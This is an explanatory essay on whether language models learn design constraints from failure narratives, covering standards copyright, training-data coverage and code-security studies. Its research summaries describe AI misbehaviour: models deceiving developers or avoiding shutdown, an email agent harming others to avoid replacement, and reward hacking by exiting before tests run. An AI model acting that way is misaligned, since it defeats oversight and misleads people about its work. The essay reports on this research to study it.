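A constraint can also be published but behind a paywall. Governments often make a private standard compulsory by naming it in a law without reprinting it, as the crib regulation does, a practice called incorporation by reference. ASTM funds its work by selling and licensing its standards, and it has sued organisations that post them online for free.

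American courts have not agreed on whether a standard keeps its copyright after it becomes part of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Since 2018 they have focused on whether posting such a standard is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled that free, non-commercial copies posted by a nonprofit, Public.Resource.Org, were fair use, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*.

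In April 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, sided with UpCodes, a company that runs a database of building codes. Anyone with an account can read the codes for free, and UpCodes sells extra features. The database included ten ASTM standards that the 2018 International Building Code had incorporated. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court reasoned that UpCodes copied the standards for a different purpose from ASTM's, to give the public access to the law. It also found that the standards are factual, that people need the whole text to comply, and that the effect on ASTM's sales was unclear.

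The court also accepted the copying of non-mandatory passages, because they may help readers understand the requirements. This could matter for design, since explanations like those in the crib standard's appendix are more likely to appear in such passages than in the requirements. But free copies can be out of date. ASTM has revised nine of the ten standards, and UpCodes shows the versions that the 2018 code made law.

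The case continues, and the court has only refused to stop UpCodes from posting the standards in the meantime. Mondaq's *IBR And Fair Use*, a legal commentary, points out that fuller evidence about lost sales could still help ASTM. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, nevertheless sees the case law moving decisively against copyright in incorporated standards.

As a compromise, the *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026*, a Senate bill with a House counterpart, would let publishers keep their copyright in standards incorporated into law if they posted them online in a free, searchable form. Mondaq objects that the bill does not address fair use, so a company like UpCodes could still win a copyright suit. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers opposes the bill in *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026), arguing that it would weaken the copyright protection that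 pays for new standards.

None of this settles whether developers may train AI models on standards. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* describes the UpCodes ruling as "not a green light for AI training". ANSI's *End User License Agreement* forbids customers to use a standard to train or prompt a model. ASTM International prohibits entering its standards into any AI tool, so an engineer who has bought the crib standard may not paste a clause into a chatbot to ask what it means.

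Such terms do not prove that the text is missing from training corpora, and public measurements of how much of it they contain are hard to find. Training data can include the Hyatt report and the federal regulations, which are free on government websites. It can also include pages from manufacturers, handbooks and parenting sites that repeat a figure like 2⅜ inches without copying the standard. A model may therefore reproduce the figure without having been trained on the standard itself.

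Even a freely available document can lose information when it is added to a corpus. In the machine-readable text of the scanned Hyatt report, part of the list of shop drawings is garbled, apparently including the entry for the hanger rods. A plain-text corpus would also lack the diagrams comparing the two rod arrangements.

### Estimating coverage

These losses multiply. Take one particular way for a design to fail, and suppose at first that it has happened no more than once. The chance that a model's training corpus explains it is

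coverage = P(happened) · P(investigated | happened) · P(published with cause | investigated) · P(in corpus | published)

The numbers below are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

| Failure | Happened | Investigated | Published with cause | In corpus | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly collapse of a public building | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 62% |
| Prototype fails a company's own test | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.5% |
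| Shelf bracket cracks at home | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.2% |

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so the gain in coverage depends heavily on which factor improves. For the prototype, including every published document in the corpus would raise coverage only from 1.5% to 1.6%. If companies published the causes of one in five investigated failures instead of one in fifty, coverage would rise to 15%. For the bracket, coverage is low mainly because hardly anyone investigates failures.

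Repetition helps. On these numbers, a single cracked bracket has a 1.2% chance of producing an explanation in the corpus. If 100 brackets crack in the same way and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one explanation gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Reports about other products can also describe a general mechanism such as fatigue, so it almost certainly appears in the corpus many times. The minimum corner radius for a particular bracket in a particular alloy is much less likely to appear.

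The calculation is wrong when failures go unreported for a shared reason. If all 100 happen inside one company that never publishes, none of them reaches the written record. The same happens when every firm in an industry settles out of court, or when a test programme's logbooks all stay in one archive.

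## How statements about failure change what a model generates

When a fatigue report is in the training corpus, it directly affects how the model continues fatigue reports. As with the design generators, training raises the log-probability of the examples, here one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whether or not the bracket described would hold. The report's explanation of a failure can change the designs a model generates only if the model uses some of the same parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for both reports and designs.

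What a model learns about failure probably overlaps with what it learns about producing designs. A textbook may explain why sharp corners crack and then give a drawing with a 5 mm radius, and a model that uses the explanation will predict the radius better. Current models also usually write out some reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning mentions fatigue, a script for a bracket will follow a passage on fatigue, as the drawing does in the textbook.

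But training can also work against the constraint. If 60% of the bracket tutorials online leave the corner sharp, a model that predicts them well will also leave it sharp 60% of the time. A model that did so only 5% of the time would produce better brackets, but the log-probability it assigned to the tutorials would be about 1.1 nats lower at that point on average, and training would push it back towards 60%. The report can therefore influence a design most when the corpus holds few examples to copy, such as when nobody has written a tutorial for the part.

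### Tutorials and failure analyses as a mixture

A simple calculation shows how a model could describe a safeguard correctly and still leave it out. Treat the model's output as a mixture of two kinds of text, with weights that depend on the request:

P(omits) = w_tutorial · P(omits | tutorial) + w_failure · P(omits | failure analysis)

Suppose tutorial-like text omits the safeguard 60% of the time and failure analyses omit it 5% of the time. A plain design request resembles the opening of a tutorial, so suppose the model gives tutorials 95% of the weight and failure analyses 5%. It then omits the safeguard about 57% of the time. A request to review and correct a design resembles a failure analysis. If that request shifts the weights to 20% for tutorials and 80% for failure analyses, the model omits the safeguard 16% of the time. This would be one source of a generation-review gap, the difference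 between how often a model recognises a flaw when reviewing and how often it avoids that flaw when generating.

These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which changes would matter most:

| Situation | Weights (tutorials, failure analyses) | Tutorial-like text omits | Model omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design request | 95%, 5% | 60% | 57% |
| Design request, twice as many failure analyses in the corpus | 90%, 10% | 60% | 55% |
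| Design request, ten times as many | 66%, 34% | 60% | 41% |
| Review request | 20%, 80% | 60% | 16% |
| Design request, after failure analyses influence tutorial-like text | 95%, 5% | 30% | 29% |

Doubling the number of failure analyses barely helps, because the request still looks like the start of a tutorial. The calculation assumes that the weight on each kind of text grows in proportion to its amount. The hopeful view of text depends on the case in the last row, where the lessons of failure analyses affect what the model writes even when it is writing something like a tutorial. Software has the same problem, since public code contains many insecure patterns.

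Real models do not keep two separate stores of text. After pretraining, the initial training on general text, developers train them further using examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality. This also changes the weights, so the share of tutorials in the corpus does not by itself determine what a finished chatbot produces.

There is evidence that cues about a text's source can change what a model generates. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. One of their models answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times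 less likely than from an ordinary model given no address.

A model trained without web addresses gained only 0.1 points in average accuracy from them, so they seem to work much better when training has included them. Gao and colleagues measured answers and tone but not designs, so their results don't show that an accident investigator's web address would make a model round more corners in its designs.

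### Descriptions and demonstrations

Failure analyses can influence tutorial-like text only if statements about a behaviour change the behaviour itself. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested this on models that are now old by training them on statements that contradicted the examples. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on demonstrations in which an assistant gave advice about objects such as chairs but refused to give advice about body parts. They also trained it on descriptions, which stated that the assistant should answer questions about particular body parts that never appeared in the demonstrations.

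The descriptions shifted the model towards answering by 0.58 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1% to 3%, although a 0.58 shift from 1% gives a little under 2%. Either way, the assistant would still nearly always refuse. The same shift would change a probability near 50% more, for example by lowering a 60% omission rate to 46%.

In another task, models wrote short profiles of teachers. In the demonstrations, most teachers from one continent were men and most from another were women, but descriptions contradicted this pattern for some countries that the demonstrations left out. The descriptions shifted the output of the smallest GPT-3 model, with 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by 0.31, and that of the largest, with 175 billion, by 0.52. A shift of 0.52 would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%, so making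 the model over 400 times larger added little. The effect was larger in Llama-2 7B, which shifted by 1.46, enough to raise 20% to 52%.

A smaller effect remained when the descriptions used "women" and the profiles used "Female", so the models were not just matching words. But the descriptions gave no reasons for what they asserted. A fatigue report does give a reason, which might help the effect generalize further. The descriptions also concerned only cases without demonstrations. Brackets are a harder case because the corpus contains plenty of bracket tutorials.

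Descriptions can also affect how a model learns from later examples. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that used words beginning with vowels. They then trained it on answers that contained more and more such words. Afterward, it produced more of them than a copy not trained on the descriptions. However, in a separate test with sample answers in the prompt, GPT-4o could work out the matching chatbot's name for only one of the three chatbots. If the main result holds for engineering, a model might learn more from a manufacturer's own good brackets if it has already trained on fatigue reports.

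Worked methods may help a model answer a wider range of questions than statements of fact do. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced a model's answers. Their method approximates how the probability of an answer would change if one document had been given more weight in training. They applied it to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and asked each 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

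The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths questions, the figures were 7% and 0%. The influential documents for those questions tended to show the method instead. For the 20 questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes in 16 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one.

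This suggests that a failure narrative may be more useful if it includes a calculation, such as the doubling of the load on the Hyatt walkway's connections. Lessons may not carry over between fields, however. Documents that helped with one type of maths problem mostly had no similar influence on other types, and designing a shelf bracket has less in common with designing an aircraft wing than calculating a slope has with solving a linear equation. The questions also asked for the calculation explicitly, whereas someone who orders a bracket rarely asks for a fatigue calculation. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data and no later training.

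### Adding documents to training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They tested the models on questions that described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated documents about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, textbook chapters and stories. In one set the AI chose the aligned action, and in the other it chose the misaligned one. Each set had about 2,800 documents per question and made up about 1% of a model's training text. The team wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

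| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The drop to 9% is much clearer, and a similar drop appeared on questions without matching documents. The effect persisted after both models received the same further training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on aligned documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

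The engineering counterpart of an aligned document would be a design diary in which an engineer considers a sharp corner, explains why it would crack, and rounds it. The synthetic documents likewise included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. Many accident reports describe the crack but never show the corrected part. Accident reports are not much like the misaligned documents either, in which an AI chose the bad action and justified it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of text in which somebody acts on a constraint than about the effect of text that describes a failure.

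Two other differences make the result hard to apply to brackets. Choosing between two written options is closer to taking an exam than to writing a script, and few engineering constraints have thousands of documents devoted to them. The team also trained each model only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

The effect faded in a larger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes testing the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then trained on maths, coding and similar problems.

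On the two-option questions, the copies ranked as expected, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third copy. When the models carried out tasks by themselves as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made alignment more prominent as a topic, whichever choice the AI in them made. If engineering text works the same way, a report on cracked corners could make a model focus more on corners, but the effect might disappear when the request looks nothing like a report.

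#### Documents followed by examples

Documents have worked better when combined with demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed rules for an AI's behaviour and the reasons for them, and then on conversations that followed those rules. In the tests, each model acted as a company email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training only on documents was also much less effective than the combination. With enough of the conversations that included reasoning, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

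A smaller experiment by the same team shows that documents can change how a model generalises from later training. The team first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained an assistant's preferences for certain cheeses by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. It then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

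The rounded corners on the manufacturer's 1,000 surviving brackets are similarly ambiguous. They could reflect a rule about fatigue, a rule about edges that cut people's hands, or a fashion. Only the fatigue rule applies to a corner hidden inside a housing. A model that has also trained on fatigue reports may therefore correctly round hidden corners, while a model trained only on the brackets has to guess.

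Li and colleagues also took a set of five rules and added either explanations or many subrules, keeping the length the same. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting the rules to justify harm. In one model, such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. This favours giving the reason for a crib's slat limit alongside the figure, although the test involved ethical choices, which leave more room for interpretation than engineering limits do.

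#### A stated belief that did not guide later training

A model can state and defend a belief that has little influence on what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. In their coding tasks, for example, a program could exit before any test ran. Models that learn to cheat like this sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A short instruction during training, telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this case, can stop the bad behaviour from spreading. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents the model read beforehand could have the same effect.

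They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But when it learned to cheat on the coding tasks, the bad behaviour still spread. The documents made the outcome worse, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them. The short instruction still worked in models that had not trained on the documents.

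Another set of documents did steer later training. These documents linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. The original model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism. After training on the documents and then on cheating, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, at least with one model and about 200 million tokens of documents. A larger or better-targeted set might have a stronger effect.

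The distinction is useful for engineering, though nobody has tested it there. If thousands of tutorials have taught a model to draw sharp corners, a few fatigue reports would have to override that habit, whereas a report that a new alloy cracks in salt water would have no existing habit to override. The experiment also tested a model trained further for a high score, so it tells us less about how a model answers an ordinary request for a bracket than about whether it still follows a constraint after such training.

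Training a model directly on the desired behaviour may be more reliable than training it on reports of failure. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for good behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training scenarios. For brackets, the equivalent would be rewarding designs that pass a fatigue test, so a report alone would not be enough.

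### Internal representations and answers

Failure text might also affect a model's internal activity without affecting its answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for a gap between internal activity and answers in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, 400 patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the doctors' label from the model's internal activity.

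The best probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%, while the model identified 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. These figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is not valid. Basu and colleagues do this to report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

The 98.2% is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It measures ranking and does not depend on a cut-off score. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards caught at one particular cut-off. The same classifier can have both figures, because one that ranks almost every pair correctly will still miss more than half the hazards if its cut-off is strict enough.

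The 45.1% also depended on a program that searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor". It missed answers that gave the same advice in other words, such as telling staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better version of the program, the figure was 72.9%.

Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while the model's answers were correct for 70% when scored with the original phrase search. Calling every case harmless would have been correct for 64%. The gap between the probe and the model is still sizeable, but only the probe had trained on labelled examples of this exact task.

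The probe may also have relied on signs of who wrote each case. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Labelling every doctor-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time, without considering any symptoms. A probe already reached an AUROC of 96% at the model's earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal may have been in the wording of the cases.

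The team then tried to correct the model's answers by altering its internal activity. The most successful method fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. Another method targeted features strongly associated with hazards but changed no answers, so a model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from it.

The same caution applies to design. A probe could probably distinguish scripts for sharp-cornered brackets from scripts for rounded ones, since the radius is in the script. This would not show that the model connects the radius with cracking, let alone that it will choose a safer radius. Triage is also closer to reviewing a bracket than to designing one, because the model is asked to recognize hazards.

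### The missing experiment on designs

A literature search found no experiment that adds failure narratives to a model's training data, or removes them, and then measures how its designs change. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes "failure-driven" training for industrial purchasing, but the failures are flaws in the model and its data, such as obsolete standards, parameters outside their valid range, and the model's failure to use facts it has already learned. *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification* (2023) describes a version of GPT-3.5 trained on short maintenance records to label faults, for example by classifying "spillage" as a leak, rather than to design anything.

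Researchers could adapt Tice and colleagues' method to brackets by training several copies of a model on the same general text. One copy would also get fatigue reports, another a list of minimum corner radii without reasons, another design diaries in which engineers round the corner, and a control copy unrelated text of the same length. They would then ask each copy to design brackets, without mentioning vibration, and test the designs in a fatigue simulation.

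The experiment need not be prohibitively expensive, because the copies could share most of their training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth. About 270 brackets from each copy would usually be enough to distinguish a 57% omission rate from a 45% one. The researchers would also need to repeat the training, since two runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models.

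The control copy would be hard to make because fatigue appears in so much ordinary writing that no filter would remove every mention of it. Researchers could avoid this by inventing an alloy with an unusual weakness and writing the only documents about it. But the model would have no existing tendency to override, so the result might be weak evidence about sharp corners, which the model has already learned from thousands of tutorials.

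## Software security as a test of whether known failures are avoided

Tests of generated software can partly substitute for tests of generated brackets. Programmers have documented their failures more systematically than most engineers, so a language model has almost certainly trained on explanations of the common ones, and a computer can test thousands of generated programs cheaply. These tests can measure how often a model's programs satisfy constraints that the model can state. They can't isolate the effect of any particular document, because outside researchers usually can't see or change what a commercial model trained on.

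MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs two public lists of known software security problems, both free to read. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists flaws that people have found in particular products. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake that cause such flaws, usually with the harm they can do and ways to prevent them.

Password storage is a simple example. A website should keep only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. But two people with the same password would then have the same hash, which makes a stolen list easier to crack. Programmers prevent this by adding a salt, a random value, to each password before hashing it. Someone who asks for a password-hashing function may not mention salt, so it is an unstated constraint. An ordinary functional test won't catch the omission, because an unsalted function still returns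 a valid hash. A security test can hash the same password twice and fail the program if the results match. This external check accepts any method of salting.

### Working programs that fail security tests

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, gathered 899 programming tasks that have both kinds of test. Most are in Python, and none of the prompts mentions a type of weakness or a security requirement. Twelve models wrote six programs for each task. Eleven were open models with 1.5 to 33 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The team also ran 80 of the tasks on two stronger commercial models and two agents, which are models that can use tools over several steps, for example to run their own code.

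| Model | Tasks | Working programs that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models | 899 | 24% to 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 899 | 21% |
| Two agents | 80 | 31% and 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 80 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 80 | 6% |

The bottom three rows are rough estimates. If each task counts as one observation, the 95% interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's 8% is about 4% to 16%. The agents used models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about agents built on stronger models.

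The flaws were consistent across repeated attempts at a task. For 86% of the insecure programs, every other program that the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature (a setting that controls how much outputs vary) was also insecure. There were at most two such programs in each case, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Still, 37% of all working programs were insecure, so if flaws had occurred at random, two programs would both have been insecure only about 14% of the time. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a program was insecure, while the model explained 6%. A habit that many models share, such as writing the program the way most tutorials do, would produce this pattern.

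Some of the tests enforce a specific limit that the prompt never gives. For one type of weakness, failing to limit the use of resources, 98% of the tasks have such a test. A model might know that the program needs a limit and choose a sensible one, but fail because the test requires a different one. Failures on these tests are therefore poor evidence that a model ignored something it knew. Tests for salt don't have this problem, since any random salt passes.

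Passing a security test is also limited evidence that code is secure. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that an automated search that finds no flaw is only weak evidence that none exists, and a security test looks for just a few flaws.

### Audit pressure

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could recognise the flaws after writing them. They developed a score called audit pressure, which compares how a model reads a finished program under two instructions. An auditor model sees the program without its comments. One instruction asks it to review the code for security, and the other asks it to review for readability and style. Both tell it to reproduce the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The auditor doesn't write anything. The method just reads off the probability that it would copy each token of the existing program, and calculates

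d(t) = log p(t | style review) − log p(t | security review)

The score is high where a style reviewer would leave the code alone and a security reviewer would change it. In one example, a line of code passed a user's arithmetic to a function that runs any code it receives. The auditor gave one token in that line a probability of 51% under the style review and less than 1% under the security review, so d was at least log(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9.

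Subtracting one review from the other removes tokens that any reviewer might change, such as a badly chosen name. The method can also detect omissions, such as a hash without a salt. No token in the unsalted hash is bad, but at the point where a security reviewer would start adding the salt, the token that actually comes next becomes less probable.

The method scores each statement by adding up its positive differences, and gives the program the score of its worst statement. Adding up the scores of all statements would penalise longer programs, and secure programs tend to be longer because they contain more checks.

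The team then took cases where a model had written both secure and insecure working programs for the same task, and tried to pick a secure one:

| Method of choosing | Secure picks |
|---|---|
| At random | 54% |
| Program the model wrote with least uncertainty | 65% |
| Lowest audit pressure, with the model auditing itself | 67.5% |
| Lowest audit pressure, with a separate 32-billion-parameter auditor | 74% |
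| The same separate auditor answering yes or no | 74% |

The self-audit gives the most direct evidence on whether models fail to use knowledge they have, because the same model writes and reviews the code. It did better than chance but only slightly better than choosing by the model's ordinary uncertainty, and its results varied a good deal. One model with 7 billion parameters chose a secure program 76% of the time, compared with 53% for random choice, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series did so 50% of the time, slightly worse than random.

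These cases also leave out the most troubling tasks, where a model failed every time. A test of whether models can locate flaws is more informative about those tasks. When the open models audited their own insecure programs, the flawed statement got the highest score 51% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The team could grade this test only where a conventional code checker had also found the flaw, so it covers few flaws that consist of a missing check. Rahman and colleagues conclude that capable models have security knowledge that they don't use while writing code. Their results support this for some flaws, but much less for the smallest models.

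### The missing false-alarm rate

A simple way to look for a generation-review gap is to give a model its own flawed programs and count how many it flags. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, did this with 89 programs, and the models that had written them flagged 70 (79%). The paper presents this alongside its main result, that 55.8% of 3,500 generated programs were flawed, as evidence that models know about flaws they still produce.

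The 55.8% figure comes from seven models and 500 prompts, while the 89 programs came from an earlier set of five models and 50 prompts, where the flaw rate was 64.8%, so the two figures shouldn't be combined. On the earlier set, the models avoided flaws 35% of the time and recognised 79% of the flaws they were shown, which would suggest a gap of 44 points.

Even the corrected gap can't be trusted, because every program in the review test was flawed. A model that called every program flawed would have scored 100%. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, and there is no way to know whether it would also have flagged programs without flaws.

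In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several models 400 flawed programs and 400 secure ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 91% of the flawed programs, but also 76% of the secure ones. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since a program labelled secure can have an unlabelled flaw. In a sample from Rahman and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure programs when the team held false alarms to 12%.

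A recognition rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. Making the model choose between a secure and an insecure program avoids this problem, because the model can't score well by flagging everything. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a secure program 68% of the time, compared with 53% for random choice. Models can recognise some flaws that they fail to avoid, but the 79% probably overstates how many.

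The flaw rates in *Broken by Default* also need careful interpretation. Blain and Noiseux found the flaws with a tool from Cobalt AI, the security startup they founded. For 1,055 findings, the tool proved that some input would trigger the error. But it examined code in isolation, and the rest of a real program might never allow that input. Blain and Noiseux built demonstrations for seven findings, and six caused a fault. Two widely used code checkers flagged only 7.6% of the programs in the smaller set, which could mean those checkers miss many flaws, the startup's tool is strict, or both.

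### Reasoning that mentions security

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to review a program before delivering it. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the reasoning of six open models on 173 tasks from two benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench, and searched it for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". When the reasoning contained such a word, 5% to 61% of working programs were still insecure, depending on the model and the benchmark.

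That range needs a comparison with programs whose reasoning never mentioned security. Their published rates imply these shares of insecure programs:

| Model | CWEval, security mentioned | CWEval, not mentioned | SecCodeBench, security mentioned | SecCodeBench, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5% | 19% | 25% | 54% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17% | 20% | 29% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 29% | 47% | 60% |
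| Gemma-4-26B | 21% | 40% | 52% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21% | 28% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50% | 33% | 60% | 62% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, programs were safer when the reasoning mentioned security, and for GLM and Kimi on SecCodeBench the share of insecure programs roughly halved. The one clear exception, Qwen on CWEval, is based on only 14 programs whose reasoning mentioned security. Thinking about security may well help, but the resulting programs are often still insecure.

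The comparison can't establish cause, because some tasks have obvious risks that could prompt both a mention of security and safer code. The word search also misses reasoning that discusses salt without calling it a security matter, and it counts remarks that security isn't a concern.

One of the Qwen runs shows more directly how a model can identify a constraint and then fail to apply it. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a piece of text supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, without a reminder from a reviewer, the model named two characters that the text must not contain. A few paragraphs later, it drafted a check that tested for neither, reviewed the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it unchanged.

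Between 52% and nearly 100% of the lines in the final programs had already appeared word for word in the reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark. A mistake in code drafted during reasoning therefore has a good chance of reaching the final program, even if the model writes hundreds more words first.

### Asking for secure code

If models have learned secure practices but don't apply them by default, asking for secure code might lead them to do so. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 cryptography tasks, with three versions of each request: one encouraged a bad practice, one was neutral, and one asked for good practice and ruled out known mistakes. Seven models answered each version five times.

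The share of programs with at least one flaw was 76.9% for the insecure requests, 74.2% for the neutral ones and 71.7% for the secure ones. Asking for security thus lowered the share by 2.5 points compared with a neutral request. GPT-5.1 improved by nearly 5 points, and its coding version did not improve.

The change was small partly because of how programs were counted. A program counted as flawed if it had any of 58 types of flaw. The secure requests often removed the flaw they targeted but left another, so the program still counted as flawed. Manolov and colleagues suggest that models may satisfy the specific instruction without making the whole program secure.

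GPT-4o, an older model, scored the programs by reading their code, and nobody ran them. Its scores matched experts' judgments about 86% of the time in a check of 210 programs. But oddly, a model with 7 billion parameters had the lowest flaw rate, at 56%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, at 89%. Longer and more ambitious programs give a judge more to object to, which may partly explain this ranking.

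Tests that run the code have found larger effects. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to complete the 119 tasks in CWEval. It wrote working, secure programs for 60.5% of them by default and for 72.3% when the prompt asked for security. Most of the gains were on tasks where its default program had worked but was insecure.

Xu and colleagues found a much larger change in six commercial models. By default, 21.8% of the models' programs were safe, compared with 84.3% when the prompt asked for secure code and 95.4% when it also described weaknesses that another model had selected as relevant to the task. The default figure is low partly because some prompts told the model to use a specific unsafe function, so in those cases it was following instructions rather than forgetting a constraint. The team judged the programs with a small classifier it had trained on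 the same dataset.

They also tested six open models on CWEval, which checks programs by running them. Each model had ten attempts per task. At least one attempt both worked and was secure in 49.7% of cases by default, 61.9% when the models were asked for secure code, and 69.6% when the relevant weaknesses were described. The rate rose here too, but by smaller amounts.

Varying what the prompt said about the weakness gives the most useful evidence of what the models know. Open models wrote safe programs 91.2% of the time when the prompt gave full descriptions and remedies, 88.0% when it gave only the weaknesses' catalogue numbers and names, and 44.2% when it gave randomly chosen weaknesses. A bare name contains few instructions, so the models must have supplied most of the remedy from their training. This is good evidence for the hopeful view that models can learn design constraints from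 text, provided that something cues the right lesson. It also fits the earlier picture of a model that mixes tutorials with failure analyses in proportions that depend on the request.

However, an ordinary user may not know which weakness to name, and *CIPHER* suggests that naming one may do little about the others. Even the named weakness can persist. Blain and Noiseux repeated their smaller set of prompts with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that stores it. The flaw rate fell by only 4 points, and errors in reserving memory, which often involve such an overflow, were almost as common as before.

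### Whether the gap is closing

The difference between 60% for the worst open model and 6% for Claude Opus 5 could mean that training is solving the problem. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested this by following seven families of models through three successive versions each. Every model wrote 100 programs for each CWEval task, with no mention of security. The team measured

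gap = share of programs that work − share that both work and are secure

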